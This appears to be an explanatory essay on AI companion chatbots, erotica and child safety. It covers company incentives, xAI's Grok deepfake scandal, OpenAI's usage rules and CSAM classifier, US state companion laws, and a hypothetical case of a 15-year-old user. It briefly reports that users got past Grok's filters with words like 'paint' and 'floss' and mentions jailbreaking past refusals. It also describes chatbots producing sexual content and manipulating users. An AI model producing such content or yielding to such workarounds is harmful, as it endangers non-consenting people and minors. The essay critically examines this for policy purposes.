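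In 2022, OpenAI pledged to fund safety and policy research even at a commercial cost. As an example of the trade-off, it said that more powerful systems often take longer to evaluate and align, which means passing up immediate profit. But OpenAI named no sum or share of its revenue, so outsiders can't check whether it kept the pledge. The pledge is also about research spending and doesn't commit OpenAI to refusing a profitable customer.

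The argument works only if the money reaches the safety team. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the last quarter, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users, or at least about 28 million per team member. If those figures are even roughly right, xAI had many users who could have helped pay for a larger team.

The commercial effect of banning erotica also depends on who a company's customers are. According to press reports in the autumn of 2025, business customers supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, while consumers paying for ChatGPT supplied about 70% of OpenAI's. A bank choosing a model for its staff gains nothing if the model can write erotica, and may worry about being associated with it. Anthropic's ban probably costs it little and may even help sales, so it is weak evidence that the company puts its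 mission before money. OpenAI had more to gain from paying adults and came closer to offering erotica. Both choices are what one would expect from the companies' customers alone, though two companies are too few to establish a pattern.

### Where refused users go

Suleyman's remark that other companies would build erotic chatbots can be read as an argument against refusing to build them. If users will get them anyway, they may be better off getting them from a company with age checks, trained moderators and something to lose. Axios quotes the futurist Tracey Follows, who expects large companies to stay out and "less corporatized, more entrepreneurial players" to build an AI equivalent of OnlyFans.

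There is plenty of evidence that some users move to other models. Project December switched to an open-weight model when OpenAI cut it off, Kumma came back with a Chinese chatbot, and role-play makes up a much larger share of traffic on OpenRouter than on ChatGPT. But the argument depends on how many people gave up instead, and these cases don't show that.

Suppose a product does one unit of harm to each of its 100 users. If the provider withdraws it and half of them move to a less careful supplier, total harm rises only if the new supplier is more than twice as harmful per person. If 90% move, total harm rises once the new supplier is more than about 11% worse. In general, refusing to serve users reduces harm when the share who move, multiplied by how many times as harmful the new supplier is per person, is less than one. This calculation leaves out any benefit that users lose, which would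 strengthen the case for serving them.

Grok offers rare evidence on how many people would go elsewhere if a mainstream company refused them, because xAI entered a market that disreputable websites already served. Sites and apps for undressing people in photographs had existed for years, yet according to The New York Times, Grok's output within days surpassed the collections of sexualised deepfakes on other websites. Some of that was surely novelty, and a website's collection holds only what people chose to upload. But Grok seems to have attracted many people who would undress a stranger when it took one free click and would not have gone looking for a special tool, so a refusal by xAI would have prevented their images.

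The case for refusal is weaker for written erotica than for deepfakes. An adult who wants a sex scene can easily find a capable open-weight model, so more of the demand is likely to move there. Deepfakes have victims who never consented, while the risk from erotica is mainly to the person who requested it, and researchers have barely measured that risk.

The displacement argument also assumes that a large company would be a more careful supplier than a small one. xAI was a large company with an enormous platform, but in this case it was probably worse than most small suppliers because it posted the results publicly under the victims' own photographs.

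### Learning from customers

OpenAI wrote in the same 2022 review that deployment had taught it "far more than would have been possible through research alone" about safety and misuse. There is good evidence for this, since no laboratory would have produced the same mixture of requests as real customers. OpenAI had prepared for propaganda but found spam for medical products, and its classifier became much more accurate after OpenAI trained it on customers' text.

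xAI learned things from deployment too, such as that people would use "paint" and "floss" to undress someone. But testers could very likely have found this in an afternoon by trying to misuse the tool before its release. People had been making sexual deepfakes for years, so this was hardly a use that nobody could have predicted. The women and children in the photographs paid for the lesson.

By its own account, OpenAI deployed much more cautiously than xAI. It started with small groups of users, piloted risky uses with a few customers, and reviewed the results before expanding. xAI put an editing button on everyone's pictures just before Christmas. A trial with a few thousand volunteers using their own photographs would have revealed the same weaknesses.

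A company also has to count misuse to learn whether its safeguards work. By March 2026, X had removed 126 posts as non-consensual or child abuse images based on reports from users in Canada. That figure includes only images that users noticed and reported, so it can't show whether the safeguards were working. The Canadian commissioner accepted that xAI had added several layers of protection but found that it had not shown that they worked.

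### Whether commercial pressure lowers standards

Steven Adler feared that AI companies would keep weakening their safeguards to compete with one another. This can happen even if no executive is cynical, because each company that does so gives the next an excuse to follow.

The Grok case fits this fear, if Virginia's account is correct. The state alleges that xAI removed standard safeguards to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users. A company that is behind has the most to gain from offering what the leaders refuse, and xAI had marketed Grok from the start as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other systems rejected. In March 2026, two months after the scandal, Musk said that Grok's image tool allowed anything allowed in an R-rated film, a comparison Altman had used to defend erotica.

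But other companies did not follow xAI. Anthropic kept its ban. OpenAI's own advisers had failed to stop its plan, but the company withdrew it partly because the scandal had frightened its investors. In this case, commercial pressure made OpenAI more cautious. The companies with the most to lose from a scandal were also the ones with large business customers, who can switch to another provider.

Pressure from investors and advertisers works only on visible harms. They object to sexual images of children because the images cause public outrage and lawsuits. They have much less reason to object to an affectionate companion chatbot that someone talks to for four hours every night, because the only visible result is a subscription fee.

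## What developers must now do under provider rules and the law

Investors and advertisers rarely see what happens in a companion app, so the limits on these apps come mostly from the model provider's rules and, since November 2025, from laws written specifically for them. As of December 2026, a developer who builds a companion app on a provider's model must satisfy both. The provider's rules and the laws treat age and sex differently, and the laws mainly bind the developer rather than the provider.

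### OpenAI's rules since 20 November 2026

OpenAI's current usage policy has no general ban on sexual content for adults. It forbids CSAM, "whether or not any portion is AI generated", as well as grooming, sexual role-play involving minors, exposing minors to sexual content, and intimate content made without a person's consent. It doesn't mention romantic companions, which OpenAI banned from its GPT Store in 2024.

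Under the Model Spec, though, OpenAI's models are supposed to refuse to write erotica regardless of the developer's system prompt. A developer who asks for an explicit scene between adults breaks no rule against sexual content, but the model should refuse. Using a jailbreak to get past the refusal breaks a separate rule against circumventing OpenAI's safeguards. Anthropic forbids erotica outright. Anyone who wants to sell it openly would do better with SpaceXSI's API or an open-weight model.

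Other parts of the policy affect companions without naming them. Developers may not use OpenAI's services to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. That could cover a companion that begs its user not to leave, but OpenAI's examples are things like scams, cheating at school and political campaigning, so a developer can't tell whether OpenAI would object. The rule on credentials is clearer. Nora can comfort Daniel about his father's death, but her developer may not suggest that she is a licensed grief counsellor.

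The policy also bars developers from using the outputs of OpenAI's models, or users' ratings of those outputs, to train a model meant as a substitute for OpenAI's, unless their agreement expressly allows it. Replika did almost exactly this when it trained its own small model on the GPT-3 replies that its users had upvoted. A companion company could still switch from OpenAI to an open-weight model today, but it would have to train that model on other data.

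### Approval in advance, for intermediaries only

Ordinary apps have not needed OpenAI's approval since 2022, but intermediaries that let third parties use its models directly now do.

It makes sense to bring approval back for intermediaries, because there are far fewer of them than apps, so OpenAI can examine each one, and each can have thousands of customers that OpenAI doesn't see. But OpenAI learns less this way than it did from reviewing each app. When it approves an intermediary, it learns nothing about a companion app that signs up with that intermediary a week later. OpenAI could require intermediaries to vet their own customers, but the policy doesn't specify whether it does. The policy also includes no approval criteria or deadline for a decision.

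OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists the requirement without giving a reason. It also tightened the wording on training rival models, which Anthropic had recently accused operators of doing with resold access to Claude. OpenAI may therefore be at least as worried about competitors copying its models as about sex chat.

Some companion products will be hard to classify. If a site like Project December opened today and let users write the character and choose the model, it would be close to an intermediary, although its owner would probably call it an app.

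### What OpenAI expects of apps with young users

Ordinary developers need no approval, but OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require API customers to use the service in line with OpenAI's documentation and to ensure that their end users do too. Some of that documentation is only advice, but the *Under 18 API Guidance* requires an organisation that serves minors to take "reasonable steps" to keep the content those minors see safe and suitable for their age. OpenAI suggests content filters, monitoring with a way to escalate dangerous conversations, and age checks where the law or the product calls for them. It can audit the organisation and may suspend or end its access after repeated or serious failures.

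Developers may not send OpenAI personal data of children under 13 unless they have first set up zero data retention, which means OpenAI doesn't store the content. This protects children's privacy but leaves OpenAI with little to examine if something goes wrong, so the developer of a toy like the Kumma teddy bear would have to do most of the monitoring itself.

The guidance applies to "organizations serving minors". It doesn't say whether an app advertised to adults becomes one when teenagers turn up.

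### Identifying users and checking text

OpenAI recommends that developers require users to register. It says that linking the account to an existing Gmail or Facebook login may help, and that asking for a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further. Only the identity card gives much indication of age, since teenagers have email addresses and some have bank cards. The other checks are more useful for keeping out banned users who try to return.

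The safety identifier, the hashed code that lets OpenAI tell one end user from another, remains optional. OpenAI doesn't carry it over from one API or session to the next. If Nora can text, talk and send pictures, her developer has to put Daniel's identifier in one field for text requests, in a header for live voice sessions and, according to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, in a field with a different name for pictures. If the developer forgets the header, for example, OpenAI can't easily connect Daniel's voice sessions with his messages. The identifier contains no information about age, and someone who opens a second account with a new email address will normally get a new one.

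The free moderation service's category for sexual content involving minors covers text only, which matters for companions that send or receive pictures. The service can flag a picture as sexual but not as showing a child. OpenAI tells developers not to treat it as a substitute for dedicated CSAM detection. OpenAI also offers ready-made teen safety policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that checks text against written rules, so developers who want a stricter standard for teenagers don't have to write one from scratch.

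### The image classifier of November 2026

Companies have mostly looked for CSAM by hash matching. Software turns each picture into a fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of pictures that investigators have already identified. This works even after someone has resized or compressed a picture, but it can't find new pictures, including newly generated ones.

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether an unfamiliar image is CSAM and separately indicates whether AI may have made it. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced the classifier together with the guidance for developers. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) helped train and test it.

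Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images uploaded by users, its new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Each flag would therefore be about twice as likely to be correct, a figure OpenAI also reports. In a hypothetical case where the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and find the same 200, raising the share of correct flags from 20% to 38%. Reviewers would look at far fewer harmless pictures, but the comparison doesn't show that the classifier finds more abuse or how much both tools miss.

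Three companies that tested it early measured different things:

- Reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video generators, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM.
- At invideo AI, a video-making service, one flagged case in four led to a ban.
- SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

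The first figure covers only the classifier's highest-confidence flags, and the second depends on invideo AI's rules for banning people. Only the third measures how much the classifier detects, and it covers only one kind of image.

OpenAI also published a model card, a document describing how it built and tested the classifier. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) draws attention to the worst result. The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups. A developer who relied on that signal alone would leave Black children much less protected. Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the figure, because other makers of these classifiers publish no model cards and their classifiers may be no better.

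ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) adds that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. ROOST makes free safety software, including Coop, a tool for reviewing flagged material, which worked with the classifier from the day of its release. (Its praise for the model card isn't independent of the praise from Rodriguez and colleagues, since one of them, Camille François, works with ROOST.)

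The classifier is free, but OpenAI has to approve each organisation that wants it. Applicants need a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. That condition is reasonable because a flag is useless if nobody acts on it, but even a two-person company must set up a review process before it can use the classifier. ROOST says Coop is the only free tool that handles both reviewing and reporting.

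None of this helps with a companion chatbot that only exchanges text, so the developer has to rely on the moderation service and any filters it builds or buys.

### Whom the companion laws bind

California's SB 243, which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines companion chatbots broadly. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the definition as a system that gives human-like answers, can meet a person's social needs, and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions, though some products are exempt. The duties fall on the "operator", meaning whoever makes the companion platform available to a user in California.

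When a companion chatbot uses another company's model through an API, the operator is normally the chatbot's developer. Bass, Berry & Sims, an American law firm, warns businesses that the definition of "operator" includes any entity that deploys a companion chatbot, even if another company developed it. OpenAI could be an operator for ChatGPT, if ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, but selling API access to Nora's developer doesn't obviously make OpenAI the operator of Nora.

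An operator must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. It must also tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could be misled. If it knows a user is a minor, it must always disclose that they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. From July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, without identifying any user. Bass, Berry & Sims points out that operators will have to count their crisis referrals accurately and may have to renegotiate supplier contracts to do so.

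SB 243 also lets anyone injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

New York's law took effect slightly earlier, on 5 November 2025. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), operators must detect signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, refer the user to crisis services, and regularly disclose that the companion isn't human. These duties apply whatever the user's age, and whether or not the operator knows it.

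More states passed companion chatbot laws in 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* counts twelve states with such laws by the middle of the year, although its list names only eleven. Oregon and Washington passed theirs in March, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. California enacted more chatbot laws in September. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that they include limits on chatbot sessions.

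The main rules for a companion developer with users in several places now look like this:

| Rule | Whom it binds | Main requirement | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | The operator, usually the developer | Crisis procedure, disclosure, extra duties toward known minors | Injured people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| New York, Article 47 | The operator | Crisis procedure and regular disclosure for everyone | Up to $15,000 a day, which the attorney general can seek |
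| Oregon and Washington, from January 2027 | The operator | Disclosure, crisis procedure, protections for minors | Individuals can sue |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | The company that markets the finished system | Telling people they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Australia's online safety codes | Online services, including companion chatbots | Age checks before access to sexually explicit material | Up to A$49.5 million |

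The European AI Act confusingly uses the term "provider" for both Nora's developer and OpenAI. The developer is a provider because it sells the finished companion under its own name, while OpenAI provides a general-purpose model and has different duties.

The Australian codes, which have applied to companion chatbots since March 2026, go furthest on sexual content because they require the service to check ages rather than act only once it learns that a user is a child. The American laws mostly rely on reminders. MultiState's map shows that some states require them every three hours for minors, while others require them every hour for minors and every three hours for adults. A developer selling across the country may find it simplest to show everyone an hourly reminder. That could help people who lose track of time, but it seems less likely to help Daniel, who has always known that Nora is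 artificial.

### Enforcement so far

Regulators have mostly asked questions. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into the risks of companion chatbots for children and ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI, Meta and xAI, to answer questions. The orders impose no rules or fines, and they went to large companies with their own chatbots, not to small developers who pay to use other companies' models. That same month California's attorney general told OpenAI of "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety for children and teenagers.

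The clearest penalty against a companion developer came under an older law, Europe's privacy rules. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million, partly because the app had lacked a working age check. The fine came two years after the order that led Replika to remove erotic role-play. Replika was running its own models by the time of the offence, so the case didn't test how a developer and a model provider share responsibility.

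It is unclear whether any court has decided a case under California's or New York's AI companion law. Enforcement may increase in 2027, since Orrick identifies private lawsuits as one of the main trends in the newer state laws, and these don't require an attorney general to act.

### A 15-year-old signs up

Suppose Nora's developer is based in Ohio and rents its model from OpenAI. Maya, who is 15 and lives in California, signs up with a false birth date that makes her 22. The developer's location makes little difference, because SB 243 protects users in California.

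At first the developer owes her only the duties it owes every user in California, such as keeping a crisis procedure. The extra duties toward minors don't apply because the developer doesn't know she is one. OpenAI's ban on exposing minors to sexual content applies whether or not the developer knows a user's age. If the developer has found some way to make Nora sexually explicit, it could break OpenAI's rules on the first evening without breaking California's rule on minors.

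In the second week Maya tells Nora that she is dreading a tenth-grade chemistry test and hates being 15. The app's memory software stores this and adds it to every later request. The hardest question in the case is whether the developer now "knows" her age. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that the answer may depend on what information an operator collects. The developer's own software uses the stored fact every day to make Nora more convincing, though no employee has read it. It would be odd if a company could use a girl's age to keep her talking and then deny knowing it. A court could still decide that the legislature meant knowledge held by a person, which would give developers a reason not to look at what their software stores.

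The damages depend on the answer and on how a court counts violations. If Maya has 30 sessions long enough to require a break reminder and gets none, a court could count one violation or 30, making the minimum damages $1,000 or $30,000. She would also have to show that she was injured.

If Maya and Nora then exchange sexual messages, that clearly violates OpenAI's rules but may not violate SB 243. The law, as California enacted it in 2025, covers visual material and statements telling the minor directly that she should engage in sexual conduct, so a purely written role-play could fall outside it. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the duty more broadly, as preventing chatbots from "suggesting or engaging in sexually explicit content". If Nora only says that she loves Maya and misses her at school, neither SB 243 nor OpenAI's usage policy plainly prohibits it, although OpenAI doesn't let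 its own teen version of ChatGPT suggest that it has such feelings.

| What happens | The developer | OpenAI | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya signs up as an adult | Follows the rules for all users | Sees an account and perhaps an identifier | Whether the app is "serving minors" under OpenAI's guidance |
| She gives her real age in a chat | Should apply the protections for minors | Receives her age in each request | Whether stored text counts as knowledge |
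| The chat turns sexual | Must stop it under OpenAI's rules | Can warn, audit or suspend the developer | Whether SB 243 covers written role-play |
| She says she wants to die | Must refer her to a crisis service and count the referral | Has trained its model to respond safely | Whether a hotline number in Nora's reply counts as the referral |
| She sends a sexual picture of herself | Must report it to NCMEC once aware of it | Scans images and reports what it finds | Who acts first if both notice |

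The free moderation service could help in the fourth case because it has a category for people who say they intend to harm themselves. The developer would still have to run the service, set a threshold and show Maya the right message. Leaving this to the model wouldn't be safe, because it might answer in character.

OpenAI's own legal position is the least settled. It isn't Nora's operator on a natural reading of SB 243, yet it receives Maya's age and messages in the same request, and its software may flag them. Her parents could sue it under ordinary product liability law, as other families have done over ChatGPT. It's unclear whether a company that only supplied the model would be liable, and the Character.AI cases ended in settlements before a jury could decide anything. The developer can't count on OpenAI to share the cost, because the protection its service terms describe for API customers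 covers intellectual property claims, not claims over an injured child.

There may soon be less uncertainty about whether a developer knows a user is a minor. On the day he signed SB 243, California's governor also signed age-verification measures, including AB 1043, which was due to start in January 2027. Under the version he signed, whoever sets up a device enters the user's age, and the operating system or app store passes an age bracket to any developer whose app is downloaded and opened. A developer who receives that signal counts as knowing the user's age range. If whoever set up Maya's phone entered her true age, Nora's developer could then no longer argue that it didn't know she was a minor.
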